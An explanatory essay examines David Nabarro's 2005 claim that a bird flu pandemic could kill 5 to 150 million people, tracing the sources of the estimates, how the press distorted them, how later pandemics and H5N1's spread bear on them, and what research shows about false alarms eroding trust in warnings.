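# David Nabarro's 2005 bird flu death forecast and the problem of crying wolf

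## What Nabarro said in 2005 and where the numbers came from

On 29 September 2005 David Nabarro, a British physician whom the United Nations had just appointed to coordinate its work on bird flu, told reporters in New York that the next influenza pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. News media around the world repeated the upper figure. The next day the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN health agency from which he was on loan, gave a much lower figure. H5N1, the bird flu virus that prompted the warning, has not caused a pandemic since, and critics of official alarmism still cite the 150 million figure.

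H5N1 normally infects birds. The first people known to have caught it were 18 in Hong Kong in 1997, six of whom died. The authorities killed all the territory's poultry, about 1.5 million birds, within three days, and WHO (2005) later suggested in a handbook for journalists that this may have averted a pandemic. People began to catch the virus again in 2003. By the end of September 2005, it had killed about 65 people in Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and Cambodia. Laboratories had confirmed a little over 100 infections, so the case fatality rate (the share of known cases that end in death) was more than half.

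A pandemic is the worldwide spread of a new disease among people, and it can be mild or deadly. H5N1 was new to humans and could make them very ill, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. WHO's handbook listed easy transmission between people as the only condition for a pandemic that H5N1 had not yet met.

Influenza had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century. WHO's primer *Ten things you need to know about pandemic influenza* gives 40 to 50 million deaths for 1918, about 2 million for 1957 and about 1 million for 1968. Epidemiologists usually estimate such tolls as excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. The results are rough, and published figures for 1918 range from 20 million to 100 million. WHO puts deaths from ordinary seasonal flu at 250,000 to 500,000 a year.

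Nabarro was 56 when Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, gave him the new post. He had qualified as a doctor in 1973 and worked in Britain's National Health Service, in a district health office in eastern Nepal, for Save the Children and for the British government's aid department before joining WHO in 1999. His new job was to coordinate the UN's agencies against the disease in birds and help governments prepare for a human pandemic, with an initial budget of $2 million. He later helped lead the responses to Ebola and COVID-19, and he died in July 2025 at 75, according to AP's *David Nabarro, British physician who led UN response to Ebola and COVID-19*.

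### The press conference and the correction

The closest thing to a transcript is the United Nations' *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza* (2005), a press-office summary that mixes quotation with paraphrase. Nabarro made several claims of quite different kinds that day.

"I am certain that there will be another influenza pandemic sometime", Nabarro said, which few specialists would have disputed. He then went further, saying, "I am almost certain that there will be another pandemic soon." The reason given in the summary is that health experts thought the world was overdue, since the last serious epidemic had been in 1918. This is weak support, because if new pandemic viruses arise more or less at random, a long gap does not make the next one more likely. The argument also leaves out the pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

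He was more careful about the bird virus itself. He was not sure he wanted to leave the impression that it was "almost certain", but it did seem "very likely", and he thought it would be wrong for a public health official to ignore the threat. It is a little unclear what he meant was very likely. The summary refers to the virus jumping into the human population, which it had already done on a small scale. CIDRAP News (2005), the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, worked from a Reuters report and took him to mean that H5N1 would soon acquire the ability to spread readily between people. RFE/RL's *Concern Mounts Over Possible Flu Pandemic* (2005) quoted him as saying that a mutant of H5N1 was the likely cause of the next pandemic. He gave no numerical probability or date for any of this.

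Nabarro then turned to the death toll. He said he was "not, at the moment, at liberty to give you a prediction on numbers", but added that "the range of deaths could be anything from 5 to 150 million". This was a conditional forecast of how many people could die if a pandemic happened, and he gave no probability for the pandemic itself. He also didn't say how likely the different figures within the range were, so his listeners could not know whether he thought 150 million deaths a serious prospect or a remote one.

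Nabarro's boldest claim was that the work of the next few months would decide whether the next pandemic killed closer to 150 million people or 5 million. In the summary he lists what the toll would depend on: where the outbreak began, how quickly officials discovered it, and how well they responded. He leaves out the deadliness of the virus, which WHO's primer counts among the main determinants. Sandman (2005), a risk communication consultant who wanted the public more worried about flu, was glad that Nabarro had mentioned a horrific case at all. But in *The Flu Pandemic Preparedness Snowball* he objected that a few months would add few doses of vaccine or antiviral drugs, and that the toll of an early pandemic would depend mostly on how infectious and virulent the virus turned out to be. If Nabarro believed otherwise, Sandman wrote, he was "nearly the only one who does".

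The press dropped most of Nabarro's qualifications. Reuters ran the headline "Flu Pandemic Could Kill 150 Million, U.N. Warns", which left out the lower end of his range. The Washington Examiner's *Fuss and Feathers* complained about the headline but mocked the full range as an admission of ignorance. ABC News' *U.N. Flu Czar Warns of Coming Flu Pandemic* (2005) merged his two statements about timing and reported that he was "certain" of a pandemic sometime soon. In London, Laurance's *WHO tries to play down expert warning of 150 million deaths* (2005) called the range a "prediction", a word Nabarro had declined to use. Rennie's *Give or Take a Million Deaths*, on a bioethics site, kept the condition but changed "could" to "would".

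Nabarro is partly to blame, because anyone who hears that a pandemic is almost certain soon, and a moment later that it could kill 150 million people, will connect the two claims. According to Rennie, Nabarro also told the BBC that the threat was like global warming and AIDS combined, but ten times faster.

WHO's influenza spokesman, Dick Thompson, responded on 30 September at the UN's regular briefing in Geneva. According to UN Geneva's *Regular Press Briefing by the Information Service* (2005), he said that Nabarro had been giving the range of expert opinion, that WHO was advising countries to prepare for 2 to 7.4 million excess deaths, and that all of this was "guess work" until a pandemic began. Reuters, in a report that Dawn printed, quoted him as saying that you could pick almost any number and one of them would turn out to be right. He told the Associated Press, whose story Fox News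 carried, that WHO "can't be dragged into further scaremongering". But the AP noted that he did not call 150 million wrong, so the Irish Times headline *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m* overstated his disagreement with Nabarro.

Nabarro's range included a severe pandemic, which WHO's range of 2 to 7.4 million left out, so the two were not rival forecasts of the same thing. In Geneva, Thompson described WHO's range as the estimate for the mildest pandemic, and WHO's handbook that December gave it as a minimum. The AP, however, reported it as the scenario WHO thought most likely. It could be both only if the next pandemic would probably be mild. Thompson argued that it would, calling 1918 "an extreme of an already rare event". His argument is reasonable, but it rests on only three pandemics in the century, one catastrophic and two mild.

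### Where the estimates came from

The UN's accounts of Nabarro's press conferences contain no explanation of his range. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Avian Flu* (2005), he told reporters on 3 November that the 150 million figure was an estimate by someone else in the UN system. He said he would not give any more numbers because people had quoted him so often, even on the Comedy Channel. The summary does not include the person's name or the method.

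Sandman read the upper figure, 150 million, as a pandemic like that of 1918 and the lower as one like 1957 or 1968. Scaling past deaths to the 2005 world population of about 6.5 billion fits this reading. In 1918 the world had about 1.8 billion people, so 50 million deaths then would be about 180 million in 2005, and 40 million, the lower of WHO's figures, would be 144 million. The 2 million deaths in 1957, out of roughly 2.9 billion people, would be about 4.5 million. These results are close to Nabarro's two numbers, which does not prove that anyone calculated them this way but makes his numbers look less arbitrary than "guess work" suggests.

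A forecaster can also build the toll from its parts:

deaths = population × share who fall ill (the attack rate) × share of the ill who die

If 30% of 6.5 billion people fall ill and 5% of those die, the toll is about 98 million.

Others had published large figures before Nabarro, and CIDRAP News' *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says* (2004) collected several. Shigeru Omi, WHO's director for the Western Pacific, had said in November 2004 that a pandemic could kill 20 to 50 million people, and perhaps as many as 100 million. Michael Osterholm, who directed the Minnesota centre, put the possible toll at up to 177 million. CIDRAP's *Osterholm says world isn't ready for flu pandemic* summarised a later article in which he gave a range of 180 to 360 million, which matches the 1918 calculation if 50 to 100 million people died in that pandemic. Henry Niman, a medical researcher in Pittsburgh,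 reached a billion by assuming that a pandemic virus would keep the 72% death rate of recent H5N1 cases. Klaus Stöhr, the head of WHO's influenza programme, rejected this as unscientific because doctors might have missed milder cases, which would make the true death rate lower.

The source of WHO's own range is clearer. Reuters traced it to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the underlying study appears to be Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda (1999). *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States* estimated 89,000 to 207,000 deaths for that country alone. It assumed that 15% to 35% of Americans would fall ill, without modelling how a virus spreads. It divided the ill by age and by whether they already had a condition that makes flu dangerous, then applied death rates from earlier pandemics and epidemics to each group. Where a rate was uncertain, a computer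 repeatedly drew it at random from a plausible range (a Monte Carlo simulation). The upper estimate is 2.3 times the lower, the same as the ratio of 35 to 15, so the published range reflects only how many people fall ill. The death rate among the ill stays at about 0.2% across the range, far below that of 1918.

The global estimate of 7.4 million deaths is higher than the American death rate alone would produce. CIDRAP News calculated that applying the rate from the worst of these cases worldwide would give about 4.4 million deaths. Whoever made the global estimate must have added something, perhaps higher death rates in poor countries. WHO's primer says only that the estimate is based on the "comparatively mild" pandemic of 1957 and is a useful planning target.

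The table lists the main figures. The last column shows how deadly the disease would have to be to cause each death toll if 30% of people fell ill.

| Estimate | Deaths | Share of 6.5 billion people | Share of the ill who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, lower | 2 million | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Nabarro, lower | 5 million | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| WHO, upper | 7.4 million | 0.11% | 0.4% |
| Omi, upper | 100 million | 1.5% | 5.1% |
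| Nabarro, upper | 150 million | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| Osterholm, upper | 360 million | 5.5% | 18% |

The forecasts disagree most about the death rate, which varies by a factor of 180 in the table. Assumptions about the attack rate vary by a factor of about three, from 15% in the CDC's lowest case to 50% in a WHO statement of December 2004. In practice, forecasters choose a death rate by choosing which past pandemic to copy, and those who copy 1918 must then decide how many people died in it. A toll of 20 million scales to 72 million today, and 100 million scales to 360 million. Even the commonly cited figures for 1918 are not always consistent. The AP reported that 2.6% of the sick had died, "or about 40 million people". If 30% of 1.8 billion people fell ill, a 2.6% death rate gives 14 million deaths, and a toll of 40 million requires a death rate above 7%.

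Scaling from 1918 also assumes that people are as vulnerable now as they were then. WHO's 2004 statement weighed better nutrition and health care against faster travel, but didn't say which would matter more. Scientific American's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* reported a more careful calculation from 2006, in which Christopher Murray and colleagues applied each country's 1918 death rate to its 2004 population and estimated 50 to 80 million deaths. Murray considered this a plausible upper limit for a similar virus. By that estimate, Nabarro's 150 million was nearly twice the upper figure even for a repeat of 1918, and WHO's 7.4 million was about a seventh of the lower figure.

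### Critics and money

It was unclear whether 1918 was the right model for an H5N1 pandemic. In early October 2005, researchers reported in *Science* that the 1918 virus had been a bird flu that mutated and jumped to humans, and South Africa's Mail & Guardian called that pandemic the only true predictor. The shared origin made a severe H5N1 pandemic easier to imagine, but it could not show how deadly H5N1 would be once it spread easily. Osterholm had already dismissed WHO's range for pandemic deaths in 2004, arguing that 2 million deaths would hardly count as a pandemic because ordinary flu killed about 1.8 million people every two years. His figure for ordinary flu was nearly twice the top of WHO's estimate for ordinary flu.

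Rennie asked why health authorities published such numbers at all if they were guesswork, since the public could do little to protect itself. Thompson answered that countries had limited money for public health and WHO had to advise them how to spend it. Sandman accepted this for medicine, because only the richest countries could afford to attempt a medical response to a severe pandemic. But food, fuel or clean water could run short anywhere if enough workers were ill or afraid to come in, so for that kind of planning he preferred a figure of 150 million or even 360 million deaths. According to Laurance, Britain was planning for 50,000 deaths. In proportion to population, that is a little over 5 million worldwide, the bottom of Nabarro's range.

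The blog post *What is the Risk from a Flu Pandemic* (2005) made a more basic complaint, that nobody had offered a probability distribution of pandemic sizes. As a rough start, it counted about 97 of the past hundred years with only ordinary flu, two with pandemics that killed perhaps a million people each, and one with a pandemic that killed tens of millions.

The post was a reply to David Dickson, who had written in an editorial for the science news site SciDev.Net that international agencies were tempted to overstate threats, "perhaps keen to squeeze extra funding from reluctant donors". His example was Nabarro's range. The blogger thought this was unfair because WHO had to alert governments without causing panic and might well waver between the two. Dickson gave no direct evidence of motive, and WHO lowered the number within a day, which an agency trying to inflate the threat would be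 unlikely to do. The charge is more plausible against Nabarro himself, whose job was to persuade governments to act and who linked the death toll to the work he wanted them to support.

Large sums followed Nabarro's forecast, but governments were already acting, and his figure was at most one pressure among several. George W. Bush had announced an international partnership on pandemic flu on 14 September, two weeks before Nabarro spoke. By 5 October the US Senate had added $3.9 billion for flu to a Pentagon spending bill, after a closed-door briefing with health officials, and on 1 November Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, mainly for domestic plans. Sandman attributed part of the American change to Hurricane Katrina, which had struck in late August and left the government afraid of seeming slow again.

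In January 2006, donors meeting in Beijing pledged nearly $2 billion for the international effort, about $1 billion of it in grants and the rest in loans, mostly from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. Interviewed that spring in Multinational Monitor's *Preventing Pandemic* (2006), Nabarro would no longer estimate the odds on H5N1 or the size of a pandemic. By then he worried that the Beijing money would not be enough to build up health services in Africa.

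## What later events show about the forecast

An influenza pandemic began in the spring of 2009, three and a half years after Nabarro's press conference. The virus came from pigs and killed far fewer people than he had suggested a pandemic could. COVID-19 killed millions a decade later, but it is a coronavirus disease, not influenza. H5N1 still does not spread easily between people. Some of Nabarro's claims were much more accurate than others, so it makes sense to assess them separately.

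### The pandemics that came

Nabarro's safest claim, that there would be another influenza pandemic sometime, came true. His claim that one was almost certain soon also came true, if "soon" is read generously. However, he gave no date, and his remark that the next few months would decide the death toll suggests he expected the pandemic sooner than it came.

The history of pandemics gave little support for "almost certain". Sandman (2005), in *Likelihood of a severe pandemic*, counted roughly three flu pandemics a century over the past 300 years, which makes the odds about 1 in 30 in any year. At that rate, the chance of one starting within three and a half years is about 11%.

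Nabarro had called a pandemic "overdue", and Sandman objected to that word too. In CIDRAP's *A severe pandemic is not overdue*, he listed nine pandemics since 1700, which began in 1729, 1732, 1781, 1830, 1833, 1889, 1918, 1957 and 1968. The gaps between them range from 3 to 56 years and show no cycle. He attributed the "overdue" argument to the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of roulette players who bet on a number because it hasn't come up all night. Sandman accepted "not if, but when" for the next flu pandemic of any kind, but he thought "not when but if" was the honest phrase for one as bad as 1918.

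Nabarro deserves some credit for predicting a pandemic that was unlikely given how often pandemics had happened in the past. But he based his forecast on the long gap since the last pandemic and the behaviour of H5N1, and neither had anything to do with the virus that emerged in 2009. He was also wrong that H5N1 was the likely cause of the next pandemic.

The death toll in 2009 was also well below his range. Laboratories had confirmed 18,449 deaths by August 2010, but doctors identify the virus in only a minority of the people it kills. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) therefore used national death records. It measured how far deaths from respiratory disease rose in 20 countries as the virus circulated, then projected the results to the rest of the world using indicators such as income, age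 structure and the number of doctors. It estimated 123,000 to 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009. A CDC-led study (2012), using a different method, estimated 151,700 to 575,400 deaths in the virus's first year.

Even the highest of these figures is about a ninth of Nabarro's lower figure of 5 million. Counting only respiratory deaths understates the toll, since flu also kills people through heart attacks and other conditions. In Argentina and Mexico, where Simonsen and colleagues could measure deaths from all causes, the total was 1.6 to 2.3 times the respiratory figure. Multiplying their upper estimate by 2.3 gives 467,000, which is still less than a tenth of Nabarro's lower figure.

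The 2009 pandemic counts most directly against Nabarro's lower figure of 5 million deaths, although critics usually attack the 150 million. One mild pandemic can show that his minimum was too high, but not that a catastrophic pandemic was impossible. WHO's minimum was also too high, since the 2 million deaths in its handbook were more than three times the highest estimate for 2009. Nabarro could reply that his forecast has not been tested because it covered only a pandemic of mutated bird flu, which is how Rennie reported the range.

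The 2009 pandemic was somewhat more serious than its death toll suggests, because it killed younger people. It killed about as many people as ordinary flu does in a season, which by the same method is 148,000 to 249,000 respiratory deaths. But between 62% and 85% of those killed in the pandemic were under 65, compared with 19% in a normal season.

COVID-19 was much worse. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, while countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. Both figures are within Nabarro's range, but they don't confirm his forecast, which was about influenza. They are relevant to the 2005 argument over whether a modern pandemic could plausibly kill tens of millions of people. COVID-19 killed about 0.3% of the world's population, including deaths from disrupted health care, compared with Simonsen and colleagues' figure of 1%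 to 2% for the 1918 pandemic. A planning range that stopped at 7.4 million was therefore too narrow for pandemics in general, though COVID-19 does not make 150 million deaths look likely.

### H5N1 since 2005

The blog Avian Flu Diary (2026) quotes WHO's latest worldwide total of 1,005 confirmed human cases of H5N1 and 479 deaths in 25 countries between January 2003 and 7 October 2026. About 65 of those deaths came before Nabarro's forecast, so confirmed infections have killed a little over 400 people in the 21 years since.

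WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) breaks down the record up to March 2026:

| Period | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | 468 | 282 | 60% |
| 2010–2014 | 233 | 125 | 54% |
| 2015–2019 | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| 2020–2024 | 102 | 10 | 10% |
| 2025 to March 2026 | 34 | 13 | 38% |

The death rate for 2020 to 2024 is low largely because the United States had 68 of the 102 cases and only one of the deaths. H5N1 had by then infected American dairy cattle. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), which reproduces a European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) bulletin, reports 76 human infections with H5 viruses in the country between April 2024 and late November 2026. Of those infected, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle and 24 to infected poultry farms.

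Five of the American cases occurred in Washington and Oregon in October and November 2026. One patient, who had other health problems, died on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. Investigators found no infections among the patients' close contacts. Sometimes the source of an infection cannot be found. A trader who crossed from Vietnam into China that November tested positive at the border, with no known exposure to infected animals. But his household contacts tested negative, and nobody has reported further cases.

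WHO and the CDC rate the current risk to the general public as low, and ECDC does the same for Europe. WHO adds that its assessment may change. These ratings give no probability or time period, so they are not strictly pandemic forecasts, and later events could not easily prove them wrong.

The death rate of H5N1 remains uncertain because doctors may still be missing the milder cases that Stöhr pointed to in 2004. KFF's *Two New Analyses Raise Questions About Fatality Rate Of Bird Flu* describes a disagreement about the rate in February 2012, when WHO had recorded 586 cases and 346 deaths. Peter Palese, a virologist at Mount Sinai School of Medicine, and colleagues argued that if 1% or 2% of exposed people had caught the virus, there had probably been millions of infections. With 346 deaths, even one million infections would mean a death rate of about 0.03%, unless many deaths had also gone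 uncounted. Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys, which look for antibodies left by past infections, supported a rate of 30% to 80%.

The dispute matters for the upper end of Nabarro's range, but resolving it would not show whether the range was right. A strain that spread easily between people would be a changed virus and might be more or less deadly than the one farm workers catch from animals.

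Nabarro became more careful about H5N1 over time. In November 2005, he had already told the United Nations press corps that the 150 million figure was someone else's estimate. When asked in October 2006 whether the warnings had been overblown, he said they had not, according to the United Nations (2006) summary. He expected bird flu and pandemic preparedness to remain a major issue for another 5 to 10 years, and complained that people are quick to call a warning exaggerated when the event doesn't come at once. Avian Flu Diary's *The Nabarro Statement* (2007) reproduces a report headlined "Avian Flu Not as Serious as First Feared", about an interview he gave after a conference in New Delhi.

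In October 2008 Nabarro told UN reporters that the threat of a pandemic was the same as three or four years earlier, that any influenza virus could cause one, and that no one could say when it would come or how severe it might be. This was a much better forecast than his 2005 one, and the 2009 pandemic began about six months later. In the UN's summaries of these press conferences, he neither withdraws nor replaces his range of 5 to 150 million deaths.

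### The probabilities Nabarro left out

Other people did estimate how likely the threat was. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields who had attended a meeting on pandemic flu in November 2005. They asked how likely H5N1 was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The median answer was 15% among the medical experts and, according to Carnegie Mellon's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006), 60% among the others.

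If H5N1 did start to spread, the medical experts expected more deaths than Nabarro did. Their median best case was 20 million deaths worldwide and their median worst case was 180 million, both higher than the corresponding ends of Nabarro's range. Bruine de Bruin said she was surprised that they expected it to be so bad. People who go to a conference on pandemic flu may well worry about it more than other specialists do, and 19 is a small sample. Still, the survey suggests that Nabarro's numbers for deaths were not far from informed opinion at the time. His "very likely" for H5N1 fits poorly with the medical experts' estimate of 15%.

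Sandman put the odds of a pandemic at least as bad as 1918 at about 1 in 500 a year, based on one clear case in about 500 years. At those odds, the chance of going 21 years without one is about 96% (0.998^21). If such pandemics came five times as often, or once a century, the chance would still be 81%. Almost anyone should therefore have expected no 1918-scale pandemic in the years since 2005, including people who thought the danger was much greater than Sandman did.

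Sandman pointed out that these rates ignored everything known about H5N1. Some virologists thought it looked alarmingly like the 1918 virus, while others thought that if it were going to adapt to humans, it would have done so since 1997. Nobody could settle this by counting earlier cases, because H5N1 was the first flu virus that scientists had watched spread so widely in birds and infect people scores of times. Earlier viruses might have done the same and then died out without anyone noticing.

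The survey's forecasts are easier to test, because they came with a probability and a deadline. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A forecaster who gives a 15% chance of an H5N1 pandemic within three years gives an 85% chance of none, and one who says 60% gives a 40% chance of none. If three years pass without a pandemic, the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.40, or about 2 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should now put about 68% on the first being right, so three years without a pandemic justify only a fairly modest shift.

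If both forecasters repeat their numbers every three years, and the periods are independent, the evidence accumulates. The table also includes a sceptic who says 1%.

| Forecast for each three years | Chance of none in 3 years | Chance of none in 15 years | Chance of none in 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 32% |
| 60% | 40% | 1% | 0.2% |

After five quiet periods the odds favour the 15% forecaster over the 60% forecaster by about 43 to 1, and after seven by almost 200 to 1. So a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, but the evidence becomes strong over a long run of misses. Even 21 quiet years do not refute the 15% forecast, because the probability of such a run under that forecast is about a third. The run favours the sceptic over the 15% forecaster by only about 3 to 1.

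The experts in the survey forecast only the first three years, so extending their numbers to later periods is an assumption. Treating each three-year period as independent is a bigger one. Suppose the pessimist thought there was a 60% chance that H5N1 could adapt to humans and would do so within three years, and a 40% chance that it never could. The first quiet period would count against this view by about 2 to 1. Later ones would add nothing, because the pessimist would already have concluded that the virus couldn't adapt. Later quiet periods probably do count against the pessimist, but less than they would if the periods were independent, since H5N1 keeps changing and the strains now in cattle are not the ones that Nabarro was worried about.

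To apply this arithmetic to "almost certain" and "very likely", someone must first turn the words into numbers, and Nabarro could always dispute the translation. Guenter Stertenbrink (2005), the correspondent who had asked Sandman for a probability, made this complaint in his reply. He argued that if experts routinely gave numbers, people could keep statistics on who predicted well, and experts would have a reputation to protect.

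Stertenbrink then worked out a figure on Sandman's behalf. A repeat of 1918 would kill about 200 million people, and one such pandemic every 500 years would mean an average of 2 million deaths in any five years. He multiplied this by five to allow for H5N1 and got 10 million. Confirmed H5N1 deaths over the next five years were in the hundreds, but that doesn't by itself show the forecast was wrong, because 10 million is an average over all possible outcomes. A 5% chance of 200 million deaths and a 95% chance of none gives the same average, though the most likely outcome by far is no deaths. To score the forecast, one would need the probabilities behind the average, or many such forecasts.

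### Whether preparation made the difference

The 2009 pandemic gives little support to Nabarro's claim that preparation would decide the death toll. In a 2008 UN and World Bank report, only 53% of the 148 countries that supplied data had tested their pandemic plans in the previous year, and about a quarter had tested them at all levels of government. The pandemic vaccine arrived too late to affect deaths in 2009, so it cannot explain the low toll.

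Preparation may have mattered more within particular countries. Simonsen and colleagues found death rates almost 20 times higher in parts of the Americas than in New Zealand, Australia and most of Europe. They list antiviral drugs, intensive care and public health measures as possible reasons, but also people's earlier exposure to flu viruses, and they did not separate these effects. Wealth alone does not explain the differences well, because Chile's death rate was less than a third of Argentina's although the two had similar economies.

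In 2006 Nabarro said that world leaders' response could well have reduced the probability of a pandemic. If he was right, his warning helped prevent one, and it would be unfair to fault him because none occurred.

Some evidence supports this. Every human infection gives the virus a chance to adapt, and infections fell steeply in several of the hardest-hit countries. Thailand had 25 cases by the end of 2009 and has had none since. Vietnam had 112 cases by then and 18 since, and Indonesia had 162 by then and 38 since. Nabarro credited the culling of infected flocks and an end to trade in infected birds, and he singled out Thailand and Vietnam for their success. In China, according to Avian Flu Diary, compulsory poultry vaccination from 2017 effectively stopped H7N9, another bird flu virus that infects people, and greatly slowed the H5 viruses. Such controls plausibly lowered the risk, but the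 case counts cannot show by how much. The gains are also not always permanent. Cambodia has had about 40 infections since 2023, after almost a decade with hardly any.

The later spread of H5N1 in animals makes it harder to give preparation most of the credit for the absence of a pandemic. In 2006 Nabarro said the virus had not yet reached the Western Hemisphere. It has since infected cattle in the United States, and WHO's *Asia-Pacific regional influenza network sharpens focus on avian influenza preparedness* (2026) reports its recent arrival in Australia and New Zealand. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 88* (2026) records 7,860 outbreaks of severe bird flu in wild birds in the year to September 2026, up from 1,927 the year before. The virus has had many opportunities to adapt to humans that nobody prevented, and it has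 still not caused a pandemic. This suggests that such adaptation is difficult for H5N1, whatever governments do.

The absence of a pandemic is very weak evidence that preparation worked. Suppose the risk over three years was 15% without any response, and the response cut it in half. The probability of three years without a pandemic would then rise from 85% to 92.5%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. To measure the effect of preparation, researchers would need to estimate how many human infections the controls prevented and how much each infection adds to the chance of a pandemic. The second number is harder to estimate because H5N1 has caused about a thousand known human infections and has never started a pandemic.

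## What false alarms do to later warnings

A false alarm here means any warning of an event that then does not happen, even if the warning was reasonable. False alarms can do harm because people who remember them may ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

The phrase "crying wolf" is a little misleading because it implies lying, and honest people also give false alarms. In Aesop's fable the shepherd boy knows there is no wolf, and LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes a version that ends with the moral that this is how liars are rewarded. Dickson, who suspected that agencies exaggerated to raise money, came closest to accusing Nabarro's side of lying. Honest people may overestimate the danger, as Nabarro probably did when he called an H5N1 pandemic "very likely". Or they may correctly report a small chance of a disaster, which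 usually doesn't happen.

Villagers who catch a liar learn that his shouts are not evidence of wolves. If a forecaster has overestimated a risk, listeners should discount the next figure but not ignore it. But if a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a disaster and none occurs, listeners should take the next 5% forecast about as seriously as the last.

The public seems to care about the difference. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked Americans who had lived through tornado warnings what a false alarm was. More than 80% described a predicted event that did not happen. Over three-quarters of those also said, without being asked, whether they thought the warning had been justified, and a few thought the forecasters had lied.

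### Experiments with false alarms

Even a sensible warning system can give mostly false alarms. Under the cost-loss rule, people should take a precaution when the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. When the precaution costs little compared with the loss, they should act even if the probability is small, so most of their precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

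*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment built around this rule, and LeClerc's thesis describes the experiment in more detail. Psychology students played road managers for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 20% or more. All but a control group got nightly advice from a computer, whose threshold for recommending salt varied between groups. Some students also saw the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 people, including the control group.

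| Computer advises salt at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Trust, advice only | Trust, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The best threshold, 20%, produced false alarms 64% of the time. Students trusted the advice somewhat more when it gave fewer false alarms, but they followed it less at the 40% threshold, where it missed most freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions, but this is a weak test because the change only lowered the share of false alarms from 64% to 60%.

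Showing students the probability worked better. At the 20% threshold, their choices matched the advice 20% more often than the control group's did, compared with 11% more often for students who got advice alone. Students who saw the probability also made better decisions. Averaged across all thresholds, trust rose only slightly, from 2.49 to 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 6, and was still below the midpoint.

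The students in this experiment saw the probability from the first night, so the experiment does not show that a probability can restore lost trust. In an earlier experiment, LeClerc found that people who first received a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested how false alarms affect responses to later warnings among 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten rounds, participants had 500 points, saw a forecast of how likely an extreme season was, and said how much they would pay for protection. For nine rounds, one group got accurate forecasts and another got forecasts prone to false alarms. When a warning came in the tenth round, the accurate group offered 330 points on average and the false-alarm group 305. The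 difference is about 8%, or 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. The stated probability had a larger influence on what people paid. But false alarms in the early rounds mattered about as much as recent ones, so their effect did not fade over the experiment.

The two experiments involve different kinds of false alarm. In the road managers' experiment, it froze about as often as the forecast probabilities implied. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues created false alarms by overstating the risk, telling people the chance of an extreme season was 60% or more when it was really 40% or less. Their participants had good reason to discount the warnings, so it is surprising that they discounted them so little.

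### Hurricanes, tornadoes and other real alarms

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) reported on interviews with 271 residents of two coastal towns within two weeks of Fran. They found that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, although anyone reasoning from the fable would expect fewer people to leave the second time. Only a few of those who said they would stay next time gave the earlier false alarms as a reason.

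However, Fran was the stronger storm, so more people might have left for it if Bertha had never happened. Dow also thought officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Residents relied on the Weather Channel and their own judgement, and fewer than 2% of those undecided about leaving next time said their decision would depend on official orders.

Tornado warnings provide more data, since about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the country with higher and lower false-alarm rates from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other factors, it found that an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The study did not measure whether people had ignored warnings.

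Surveys of what people did when warned have given contradictory results. Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. They estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. But the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced was unrelated to the actual number, and made no difference to whether they acted. False alarms seem unlikely to have put people off if they hadn't noticed them, so something else about those counties may explain the difference.

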